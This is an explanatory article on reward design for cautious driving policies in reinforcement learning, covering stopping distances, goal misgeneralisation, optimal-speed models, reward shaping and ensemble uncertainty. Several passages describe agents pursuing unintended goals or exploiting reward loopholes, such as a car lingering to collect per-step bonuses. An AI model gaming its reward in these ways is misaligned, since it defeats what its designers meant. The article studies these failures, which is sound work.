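# Reward design for cautious behaviour in learned policies, and its effect on generalisation

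## What a cautious reward is and why it might help in unfamiliar conditions

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. An agent, for instance the software that steers a simulated car, observes its surroundings and acts, and after every step a formula called the reward function scores the result. The rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes is its policy. Today that rule is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network so that the scores add up to as much as possible. Their sum over an episode (a single drive, say) is the return. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives it in the usual form,

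R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, is a number usually just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A cautious reward is one under which the best policy trades some progress for a lower risk of harm. Driving rewards often include some caution. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) gave their simulated cars a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where v is the speed in metres per second, so the penalty for the same collision is about 1.8C at 30 km/h and 2.4C at 50 km/h. C is an example of a caution weight, which sets how much safety counts against progress. Sisask et al. drew C at random because they wanted varied traffic, but a designer who wants one careful car has to choose it.

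A reward like this can make a car drive carefully on the roads where it trains, but it is harder to know whether that caution helps on other roads.

### A dry-road car meets snow

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy is trained in and those it is used in. Situations unlike those in training are called out-of-distribution, and generalisation is how well the policy performs in them. Korkmaz sorts work on generalisation by which part of the environment or the training changes. Snow changes at least two things, the car's view of the road and its response to braking. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SceneFactory* that research on bad weather has mostly dealt with the first. In *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, the agent learned to drive in clear noon weather and then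 had to make out the lane lines in rain and at sunset.

The brakes are where speed matters most. A car first covers some ground while the driver or the software reacts, and then it slows at a rate that friction limits to μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is the acceleration of gravity. The distance it needs is therefore

d = vt + v²/(2μg)

with t the reaction time. The table takes t as one second, μ as 0.7 on a dry road and μ as 0.2 on snow. These are round, assumed values (Zhu and colleagues use 1.1 for dry asphalt in their simulator), but the pattern does not depend on them.

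| Speed and surface | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry | 14 m | 14 m | 28 m |
| 50 km/h, snow | 14 m | 49 m | 63 m |
| 30 km/h, dry | 8 m | 5 m | 13 m |
| 30 km/h, snow | 8 m | 18 m | 26 m |

Suppose a policy has learned on dry roads to keep 28 m clear ahead at 50 km/h, which is just enough to stop on dry asphalt. On snow, if something blocks the road 28 m ahead, the car reaches it at about 42 km/h. If the car had been travelling at 30 km/h, it would stop with 2 m to spare, even though the policy has not detected the change in surface.

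Zhu and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They trained a driving policy only on dry asphalt and tested it on 64 unseen road layouts. It reached its destination 77.9% of the time on dry road, 78.0% on a moderately wet one (μ = 0.86), and 8.0% in a simulated downpour that cut friction to about 0.001. A second policy, trained partly on wet roads, did about the same in the downpour, at 8.2%. When tyres have almost no grip, the choice of policy hardly matters. Caution can therefore only help at friction levels between the moderately wet road and the downpour. Zhu and colleagues did not test this range, which includes snow.

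### Three ways caution could help

Errors do less damage at low speed. Suppose the obstacle on the snowy road appears 20 m ahead, too close for either car to stop. The car that was doing 50 km/h hits it at about 47 km/h, and the car that was doing 30 km/h hits it at about 17.5 km/h. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so the faster car hits with roughly seven times as much energy. This is true whether the agent misjudged the surface, overlooked the obstacle or took a wrong turn.

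Caution also helps protect against errors in what the policy has learned about how cars and roads behave. With 28 m of clear road, a car travelling at 50 km/h can stop in time only if the coefficient of friction is at least 0.7. At 30 km/h, it can stop in the same distance on any surface with a coefficient of at least about 0.18, so the policy doesn't need to know which of these surfaces the car is on.

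The second argument depends on a spare margin, which exists only if the reward requires more caution than the training conditions justify. A collision penalty alone may not do that. An agent that trains on dry roads, in a simulator with few surprises, will learn that 28 m is enough at 50 km/h. If it never collides at that distance, doubling the collision penalty changes nothing. The designer has to reward the extra margin directly, for example by penalising speed, which *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists as a common safety term. This also slows the agent on dry roads, where the extra margin brings little benefit. A kilometre takes two minutes at 30 km/h and 72 seconds at 50 km/h.

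The third and weakest argument is that caution gives the agent a safe default when its inputs are unfamiliar. If driving slowly was right almost everywhere in training, the network may also drive slowly when the road turns white. However, rewards shape a network's outputs on inputs that occur in training, but they don't determine its outputs on other inputs. The network may tend toward some default on those inputs, but that default isn't guaranteed to be slow driving.

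The other two benefits depend on this one. Low speed makes errors on snow less harmful only if the policy still drives slowly there, and the hedge helps only if the policy still hedges there. The stopping distances show how much caution would help if it persisted after the shift, but not whether it does persist.

### Caution everywhere, or only where things are unfamiliar

A designer can reward caution at all times or only in unfamiliar conditions. The main advantage of constant caution is that it doesn't require a way to detect unfamiliar conditions, but it makes the policy perform worse in familiar ones. In *V-Max* (2025), a framework for training driving agents, a simple safety reward produced a policy that drove accurately but conservatively and made little progress. A very slow car can also endanger the traffic around it.

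Caution reserved for the unfamiliar costs little on ordinary trips. It needs a signal, though, and the signal has to fire in conditions that nobody prepared for. That is a taller order than adapting to a hazard the agent already knows. The second policy in Zhu and colleagues' experiment had an easier task: wet surfaces made up 10% of its training worlds, and four of its inputs described the road surface. It did learn something from this. Zhu and colleagues measured the deceleration a car would need to avoid hitting a neighbour, which is the squared closing speed divided by twice the gap, and averaged the worst value of each episode. Between dry and moderately wet road this figure fell from 37.1 to 27.8 m/s² for the policy with wet-road experience and rose from 50.2 to 58.7 for the dry-only policy. (No tyre can brake that hard. Such values mean that cars came very close at speed.)

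Both policies had the same reward. One drove more gently because it had been exposed to wet roads and could recognise them, so the result is stronger evidence for varied training than for cautious rewards. The comparison also involves just two trained networks, in a simulator whose friction model has not been checked against real braking. About the same share of cars reached their destination under each policy.

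### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

How much caution can help depends on how the policy fails. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguished two kinds of out-of-distribution failure. In a capability failure, the policy no longer does anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

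Capability failures are the kind most people would expect. Conference slides by Langosco and colleagues give the example of a video-game agent that receives images with altered contrast. Zhu and colleagues produced a capability failure in driving by training a policy on simplified physics that left out suspension and sideways slip. The policy reached its destination every time in that simulator, but only 47.3% of the time with full vehicle dynamics, and its collision rate rose from 3.4% to 14.7%.

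The classic demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 only for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right end, against a wall, and then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. It had apparently learned to move right, even though the reward function was correct throughout.

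In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed both failures in a single agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed faithfully and accumulated penalties, even though it could observe them. Its competence at following led to a worse outcome than doing nothing, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

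CoinRun is no longer very difficult. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved generalisation, and Shah and colleagues got agents to generalise by scattering coins over the rightmost 20% of the level. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, an agent went back for the coin after further learning on the test levels without reward. These methods all give agents experience of coins in other places, and it is unclear how much of this experience other tasks would need. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that ordinary training in two of their three maze games produced the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished the two goals.

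They also proved why rare cases have so little effect. If the return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one, a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best possible return can therefore end with such a policy when α is no larger than ε.

The resulting goals are also fairly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a given shape and colour, then offered them pairs of objects in new combinations. A single score for each object was enough to predict which one an agent would favour in about 90% of held-out pairs. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a later stage rewarded something else. These are toy mazes, but the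 results suggest that a late round of training in careful behaviour might not remove a wrong goal learned earlier.

### What slowness can and cannot soften

There is a reasonable case for caution as a protection against capability failure. Langosco and colleagues note that the only risks from such failures are accidents due to incompetence, and low speed makes accidents rarer and milder. If a policy's estimate of grip is wrong at 30 km/h, the car has more room to recover than it would at a higher speed, and does less damage if it fails to. This assumes that the failure doesn't affect the slow driving itself, but a network that can no longer steer properly may also stop keeping its speed low.

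A cautious reward does not correct goal misgeneralisation. If an agent trains on CoinRun with a speed penalty and the coin always at the right-hand end, it will probably walk carefully past the coin when the coin is moved. The penalty affects how the agent moves but gives it no information about which of two goals, indistinguishable in training, the designer meant. Likewise, a delivery car that has learned to follow the main road, because every training address was on it, will still arrive at the wrong address, though more slowly and with less damage. Moving slowly does give a person who is watching more time to notice and step in.

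A more pessimistic training objective does not necessarily help either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the levels where their return was lowest. In a maze game, levels that no policy could solve made up about 80% of the selection in most runs, and the agents did not become competent even at ordinary levels. Selecting levels by regret, the shortfall from the best return achievable on that level, was much better at preventing agents from learning the wrong goal, because unsolvable levels have no shortfall and so are not favoured.

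In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested a CoinRun agent that could stop and hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure. This raised its score, but when the trigger was uncertainty about which action to take, the agent mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely at the misplaced coin itself. Asking at random moments worked better than that, and about as well as a dedicated anomaly detector. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the network had no internal representation of the coin, because it never needed one during training. If so, no measure of unfamiliarity based on the network's internal state could have flagged the coin as out of place.

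An agent can learn to keep taking precautions after the danger has gone. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples in a world with monsters, where shields gave protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of that time. In longer tests, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the world without monsters, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

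## Writing a reward under which driving slowly is the best policy

Most driving rewards are sums of several terms, and nearly every term affects how fast the best policy drives. A designer who wants the car to drive slowly has to know whether each term raises or lowers that speed.

### The usual terms

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorts the terms of published driving rewards into four main groups: safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Most of the examples in this section come from *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), which lists the terms of ten such rewards, partly from correspondence with the researchers who designed them.

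The simplest progress term is a single reward for reaching the destination. Because this reward comes only at the end of the trip, designers often also reward the car at every step for either the distance it has covered or its speed. Speed multiplied by the length of a step is distance, so over a fixed route a reward proportional to speed adds up to the same total at 30 km/h as at 50 km/h. The pressure to go fast comes from discounting, which favours early rewards, from a time limit, or from an explicit time penalty. Isele and colleagues, who trained simulated cars to cross intersections, deducted 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds.

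Other rewards set a target speed and penalise deviations from it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that rewards for following another car or keeping to a lane usually centre on a desired speed. Abouelazm and colleagues object that the target is typically just the speed limit, whatever the traffic or weather. On a snowy street with a limit of 50 km/h, such a reward penalises a car for slowing to 30 km/h.

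Collision terms favour slower driving. The simplest deducts the same amount for any crash, whether a bump in a car park or a high-speed impact. LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, instead deducted 1000(v² + 0.5), where v is speed in metres per second. Some designers also penalise near misses, often using the time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to meet if neither changed course or speed. A penalty that starts when this time falls below a threshold slows the car in traffic but has no effect on an empty road.

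Penalties for leaving the lane or the road mostly matter in bends, where a fast car runs wide. In CIRL, a tenth of a second on the pavement incurred a 100-point penalty, the same as hitting a pedestrian. Comfort terms penalise hard acceleration, braking and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), so they favour lower speeds before corners and stops. However, Abouelazm and colleagues warn that penalising hard braking can conflict with safety, since an emergency may require it.

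### The best speed in a simple model

A small model shows how the time and crash terms settle the speed between them. Take a car that drives a fixed route at a steady speed v, and count its costs per metre. A metre takes 1/v seconds, so if each second costs c, time costs c/v. Suppose that crashes occur at a rate of kv² per metre and that each one costs C. The total cost of a metre is then

J(v) = c/v + kCv²

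Squaring the speed is a plausible assumption, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, but real crash rates may follow another curve. The constant k stands for everything else that makes a road dangerous, such as traffic, poor visibility or lack of grip.

At low speeds the first term dominates and at high speeds the second does, so there is a single best speed in between. It lies where the slope of J is zero:

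−c/v² + 2kCv = 0, which gives v∗ = (c/2kC)^(1/3)

Doubling the crash penalty C multiplies v∗ by 2^(−1/3), which lowers the best speed by about 21%. A car whose best speed was 50 km/h should now drive at about 40. Its trips take 26% longer and it crashes 37% less often per metre. Lowering the best speed from 50 to 30 km/h requires multiplying C by 4.6. These figures depend on the assumed curve relating crashes to speed. If crashes rose in proportion to speed, doubling C would lower the best speed by 29%, and if they rose with its fourth power, by 13%.

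Only the ratio of c to kC matters, so halving the time penalty has the same effect as doubling the crash penalty. The danger of the training roads therefore matters as much as the crash penalty. If the simulator is eight times safer than the real street, the agent learns to drive twice as fast as it should on the real street, unless the designer raises C eightfold. If the simulator contains no crashes, k is zero and C has no effect, as with the car trained on dry roads.

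Slow driving also has to earn more reward than leaving the car parked. At the best speed, v∗, the time and crash penalties add up to 3c/2v∗ per metre. If a completed trip earns B per metre and a parked car earns nothing, driving is better only while B is larger than 3c/2v∗. For example, if B is three times the time penalty per metre at 50 km/h, driving is better only while v∗ is above 25 km/h. Raising the crash penalty more than eightfold pushes v∗ below 25 km/h, and the best policy is then to leave the car parked. A crash penalty therefore produces slow driving only over a limited range, and where that range ends depends on the reward for arriving.

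### Three penalties compared

The designer can raise a fixed crash penalty, use a crash penalty that grows with speed, or penalise speed itself. The table compares these options, each balanced against the same time penalty, with weights initially set so that the best speed is 50 km/h. The crash penalty that grows with speed is Dv², where D is its weight and v is speed. The flat speed penalty has weight s and depends only on speed, not on how dangerous the road is.

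| Cost per metre, besides time | Best speed | After doubling the weight | With eight times the crash risk | With no crashes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed crash penalty, kCv² | (c/2kC)^(1/3) | 40 km/h | 25 km/h | no limit |
| Growing crash penalty, kDv⁴ | (c/4kD)^(1/5) | 44 km/h | 33 km/h | no limit |
| Flat speed penalty, sv | (c/s)^(1/2) | 35 km/h | 50 km/h | 50 km/h |

Both crash penalties slow the car more where the road is more dangerous, provided the agent can tell which roads those are. The growing penalty has the advantage that slowing down reduces both the chance of a crash and the penalty for one. Replacing a fixed penalty with a growing one of the same size at 50 km/h lowers the best speed to 44 km/h. A penalty of Dv² alone would be almost zero for a collision at walking pace. The extra 0.5 in the LeTS-Drive formula prevents this.

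The flat speed penalty does not depend on danger, so it slows the car as much on an empty road as outside a school, and it still works when training contains no crashes.

It is easy to misjudge how a speed penalty accumulates, because simulators give rewards per time step. A penalty of bv per second adds up to b per metre at any speed, so on a fixed route without discounting it doesn't change the best speed. To slow the car there, the penalty per second has to rise faster than speed does. For example, a penalty of sv² per second comes to sv per metre, which is the version in the table. If each episode instead lasts a fixed time and the car receives a reward of p per metre, the best policy maximises pv − kCv³ per second. In that case a penalty of bv does slow the car, because it reduces p to p − b.

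Paying for safe driving has the opposite trap. A bonus of b for every second without an accident lowers the net charge for time from c to c − b, and once b exceeds c, the best policy is to put off arriving for as long as possible. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, warns about this effect of repeated per-step bonuses. The rewards listed by Knox and colleagues include an example, from an urban driving agent by Toromanoff and colleagues. At each tenth of a second it paid 1 minus the deviation from the desired speed divided by 40 km/h. Over a kilometre with a desired speed of 30 km/h, a car at exactly that speed collects 1,200 points, and a car at 15 km/h collects 1,500, because it spends twice as long on the road. (Toromanoff and colleagues avoided the problem by training on routes without an end.)

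### Shaping that cannot change the best policy

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward to steer learning. One kind of shaping leaves the best policy exactly as it was, so it cannot make a car cautious in the sense that matters here. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described it with a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to every state. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

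F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. They also proved that for any extra reward on transitions that doesn't have this form, there is some environment and some original reward for which the optimal policies under the new reward are not optimal under the original one.

The first half has a short proof. Over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted extra rewards are

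[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last cancels in the sum, leaving γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is zero in every state that ends an episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same holds for a task that never ends, as long as Φ is bounded and γ is below 1. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the extra reward shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

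Suppose a designer tries to discourage speed in this way and sets Φ to minus the speed in metres per second, with γ at 0.99. A car that goes from rest to 10 m/s in one step loses 9.9 points. Every step at constant speed then earns 0.1, and the final step earns 10. The discounted sum is zero. A car that drives at 5 m/s loses 4.95 at the start, but its discounted sum is also zero. The car can't gain by repeatedly speeding up and slowing down either, since, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out for loops in general, individual steps may earn points but the discounted total doesn't change.

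Crashing doesn't change the shaping total either. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows this for an agent that has to reach a goal without stepping into lava. Episodes that end in death receive the same shaping total as episodes that end at the goal, so only the task's own reward separates them. If a designer tries to get around this by giving a wrecked car a potential of −100, Φ is no longer zero at the end of the episode, and the term γⁿ × (−100) stays in the sum as an ordinary crash penalty.

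Shaping can still change what an agent learns in practice. Many learning methods keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the return that follows each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with this kind of shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose Q-values start at Φ. The shaping is in effect a first guess about which states are good, and a good guess speeds up learning. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad guess can slow learning without limit or lead the agent to explore in the wrong places. The theorem doesn't rule this out.

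The lava example shows how a reasonable guess at the potential can mislead an agent. The potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5, because death resets the potential to zero. This advantage disappears over the whole episode, since an agent that dies misses the shaping rewards it would have collected later. Early in training, the agent has no reliable estimate of those later rewards, so it may be drawn to the lava for a while. Adding a constant to the potential changes the step-by-step rewards without changing the ranking of policies, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such a shift to make shaping work better.

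A potential that is low near obstacles might therefore produce a more careful car if training stops early, or reduce crashes during training. But more training should gradually remove the effect, and the potential offers little help on unfamiliar roads. If an agent keeps a separate estimate for every state, the initial estimate is the same for all actions in a state, so it gives the agent no reason to brake in a state it never saw in training. Neural networks carry estimates over from one state to another, and the theorem doesn't cover how they behave in unseen states.

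The same applies to any caution term that fades out. One method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) gradually reduces the shaping reward to zero by the end of training, which restores the original optimum by design. A designer who wants lasting caution has to add a term that changes which policy is best and keep it in the reward. The crash and speed penalties in the table do this, but the theorem doesn't cover them, so the designer has to check separately what the new optimum is.

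### Comparing a crash, a safe trip and a parked car

Knox and colleagues proposed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, ten of which they examined closely. Two of the checks need only three imagined episodes: a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway, a drive that reaches its destination safely, and a car that stays parked. People would rank the safe trip first, the parked car second and the crash last. The designer adds up the rewards for each episode, without discounting, and checks whether the totals fall in that order.

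A crash was possible under nine of the ten rewards, and in seven of those nine it scored higher than the parked car. The table lists five of the nine, including the two in which the crash did not score higher. CARLA is a widely used driving simulator. The roundabout reward comes from Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues, intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
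| LeTS-Drive | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Chen and colleagues, roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, Knox and colleagues print −515.71. The reward as they describe it gives about −2,342, and their final result for LeTS-Drive rests on that value.)

The failures usually occur because the collision penalty is too small relative to the rest of the reward. The CARLA reward gave one point per metre and deducted 0.00002 for complete collision damage, so a car that crashed after 500 m kept almost all of its reward. The roundabout reward deducted one point per second and ten points for a collision, so a car lost as many points by waiting ten seconds behind an obstacle as by hitting it.

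Under these rewards, a safe trip still scores about twice as much as a crash, so the best policy is to avoid crashing when the car has a choice. The flaw appears when the car cannot be sure of a safe trip, as in a snowstorm, and would do better to stay parked. Seven of the nine rewards give the agent no reason to do so, however likely a crash is.

For the two rewards with the right order, Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk they tolerate. Let p be the probability of a safe trip at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

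G(parked) = p·G(safe) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

For the intersection reward this gives p = 0.8349, or about five safe crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 m long and the car crashes halfway, so the expected distance per collision is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × 0.02 km, or 0.11 km. Any policy that crashes less often than once every 110 m scores better than one that never drives. The LeTS-Drive reward is stricter, with a threshold of 1.02 km per collision. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the collision rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. All nine rewards would accept a policy that crashes more often than those drivers, and even the LeTS-Drive reward would accept one that crashes 2,000 times as often.

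The comparison is slightly unfair to LeTS-Drive. Its cars averaged 1.35 m/s, about walking pace, while the human figures count collisions serious enough for a police report. Because the penalty grows with speed, a crash at 50 km/h would lose about 193,000 points, and if the other two returns stayed the same, the threshold would rise to roughly 87 km per collision. That is still far below the roughly 2,000 km implied by the estimate for drunk teenagers. One of the other seven rewards came from a racing game, where safety standards don't apply. Knox and colleagues also had to assume speeds and route lengths for several papers, but other reasonable assumptions would hardly close such wide gaps.

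The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to reach even the drunk teenager's standard. Nobody sets the penalty that high for a practical reason. An agent crashes constantly early in training, so it would learn, correctly, that it should not drive, and might then stay parked for good. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Raising the weight, unlike fading out a caution term, leaves the full penalty in force at the end of training.

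Another of their checks applies directly to speed penalties, because they argue that a reward should measure outcomes such as arrival and damage and leave the agent to work out how to drive. They judged that 13 of the 19 publications broke this rule by rewarding particular ways of driving. Of the ten they examined closely, eight broke it, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy. Such shaping can backfire, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

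A speed penalty breaks the same rule, since going fast is not itself a harm. Knox and colleagues allow exceptions if the designer can justify them, and hazards missing from the simulator are a reasonable justification. But the penalty depends on the designer's judgement that slower is safer, which is wrong for a car that has to merge into fast traffic. If the hazard can be simulated, it is sounder to include it in training and penalise the crashes.

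The eight research teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards had all adjusted terms or weights by trial and error until the agent drove satisfactorily. A reward tuned this way may suit only the test conditions, so the caution it produces may also fail to carry over to new ones. For example, a speed penalty that produces sensible driving in one simulated town could, in a place with different traffic, be too weak or strong enough to stop the car altogether.

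A penalty more selective than a flat one needs a signal of unfamiliar danger, which could be the agent's own uncertainty. Giammona and Neuberg's *Safety Distance* instead proposed penalising the agent for being close to anything that changes rapidly, such as a fast car or a sudden drop. They did not test this penalty with a learning agent and only displayed the computed distance during a random walk.

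## Making the agent slow down where its predictions are uncertain

To make a car slow down mainly on unfamiliar roads, the designer needs a number that rises when the agent's predictions become unreliable. A common choice is the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task. The networks should give similar outputs where the training data determine the answer, and more varied outputs elsewhere, because little constrains them there.

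Designers use this disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as the agent gathers data. A car trained on dry roads should have high epistemic uncertainty on snow. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, such as whether a pedestrian steps into the road, and more data does not reduce it.

### From disagreement to speed

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, worked with small robots that had to learn to avoid obstacles by hitting some of them, and they wanted the robots to hit gently. At each step the robot considers a fixed list of short manoeuvres, works out a cost for each, carries out the first step of the cheapest and then plans again. Part of the cost is for missing the task's target speed. The rest is a collision cost, which the robot computes as follows:

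1. Each network in the ensemble receives the camera image and the planned manoeuvre, and outputs a number. A large negative number means that a collision is unlikely, and a large positive one that it is likely.
2. The robot takes the mean m and the standard deviation s of these outputs. The standard deviation is the spread, or disagreement.
3. It adds the spread to the mean, with a weight w, and turns the sum into a probability P = L(m + ws). Here L is the logistic function, L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
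4. It multiplies P by Dv², a crash penalty that grows with the square of speed.

Suppose the mean is −3. If the networks agree perfectly, P is L(−3), or about 0.05. If their spread is 2 and w is 1, P is L(−1), or about 0.27. The disagreement alone makes the robot treat a collision as 5.7 times more likely.

How much the robot slows down depends on the task. As a simplification, let the task pay a fixed amount a for each unit of speed, and let P stay the same at all speeds. The robot then maximises av − PDv², and its best speed is

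v∗ = a/(2PD)

The best speed is inversely proportional to P, so it falls by the same factor of 5.7. A car that would drive at 50 km/h where its networks agree would drive at 9 km/h where they disagree. Other task terms produce a smaller slowdown. If the car is instead penalised for the time it takes on a fixed route, and P is the risk per metre, the best speed varies with the cube root of 1/P and falls only to 28 km/h. In the robots of Kahn and colleagues, P could also change with speed, because the planned speed was one of the networks' inputs.

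The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because the logistic function is almost flat at both ends. Imagine that half the networks output −4 and the other half −12. They disagree a great deal, with a spread of 4 around a mean of −8. As probabilities, though, the two outputs are 1.8% and 0.0006%, and the disagreement has nearly vanished. With w at 2, adding the spread before the logistic function gives L(0), or 50%. Adding it afterwards gives only 2.7%. (With w at 1, both orders happen to give 1.8% for this pair, so the choice matters most to a designer who wants strong caution.)

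The robot uses a fixed formula to recalculate how cautious to be at every step. Its caution in unfamiliar places therefore doesn't depend on a trained policy, only on the networks' outputs remaining informative.

### Gentler crashes while learning

Kahn and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone, which had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a cylinder using only a 16-by-16-pixel camera image. They trained 50 networks, each on a different random resample of the drone's experience, and created more variants by switching off random units within each network. They retrained the networks after each of 20 rounds of 20 flights, and repeated every experiment five times.

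With w at zero the quadrotor came close to the target speed, but it had high-speed crashes on the way there. Positive values of w made the crashes slower. Large values also slowed the learning, and the robot never reached the best performance.

The researchers then replaced the spread with a constant to check whether the benefit came from the uncertainty estimates or simply from flying more slowly. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make the robot safer and made it worse at its task, while a constant of 100 made it much safer but made it fly badly. Adding 100 before the logistic function pushes P to practically 1 whatever the camera shows, so this version amounts to a flat penalty on squared speed. Raising the collision weight D without using the spread did not reduce crashes, likely because D has almost nothing to multiply when the networks wrongly put P near zero.

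A real quadrotor then learned to fly around one obstacle at a target speed of 1.6 m/s. It used only five networks because it had to plan in real time. Each of the five repetitions started from the same six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training, a pilot took over when a crash was imminent, and each takeover counted as a collision. With w at 2, the quadrotor had substantially fewer collisions than with w at 0, especially at high speeds, but it learned more slowly and was still short of the desired performance at the end.

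The result for a one-tenth-scale model car was weaker. The car's target speed was 1.2 m/s, and it could hit things at full speed. With w at 1 it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than with w at zero, and both versions finished almost 70% of their drives without a collision. Each version had only two runs of about 15 minutes' driving, so chance could explain the difference in crashes.

These experiments mainly measured dangerous collisions while a robot was learning in an unknown place. They did not test a trained robot in a new place, so they are only indirect evidence about generalisation. Early in learning, an ensemble has little data, so its members' predictions are likely to differ almost everywhere. Uncertainty is harder to estimate after training, because the predictions have to agree on familiar roads and still differ on new ones.

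### Practising on many cars before driving a new one

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) came closer to that test. Its agent first trains in many versions of a task where failures do no harm, such as simulations, and then has to cope with a version outside the range it trained on.

In the driving task, a simulated car has to turn right at a corner without touching the edges of the road. The car's width varies between 0.05 and 0.10 simulator units during training, and the agent does not receive it as an input. An ensemble of five networks learns to predict where the car will go and whether it will touch an edge. Because the same turn may be safe for a narrow car but not for a wide one, the predictions cover a range of outcomes.

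When the agent meets a new car, its planner becomes cautious. At each step of a planned manoeuvre, it counts the networks that put the probability of a catastrophe above a threshold β, normally 0.5, and subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward for each one. The penalty was 10,000 points and the bonus for reaching the goal was 100, so the agent would accept almost any delay to avoid a penalty. As the agent drives, it adds its new experience to the training data and retrains the networks. Their predictions become narrower, and the agent can drive more freely.

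Zhang and colleagues tested cars up to 0.20 wide, twice the training maximum. At that width, only the voting rule completed the turn, while the other methods hit the edge in nearly every episode. In a separate comparison at a width of 0.15, they ran the same networks with and without the rule. The agent with the rule drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while the one without it clipped the corner. Because both agents had the same training, the difference must come from the caution. The experiment with wet and dry roads could not separate the effect of caution from that of training.

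The rule also helped in other tasks, though not equally:

| Task | Change after training | Result with the voting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated running robot | A different joint disabled | Reward of about 1,400, against nearly 1,200 for the same planner without caution |
| Robotic hand rotating two balls | Smaller or larger balls | Fewer drops at all six sizes, higher reward at five |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Poles up to about three times the longest in training | Later falls, but a fall in nearly every episode with the longer poles |

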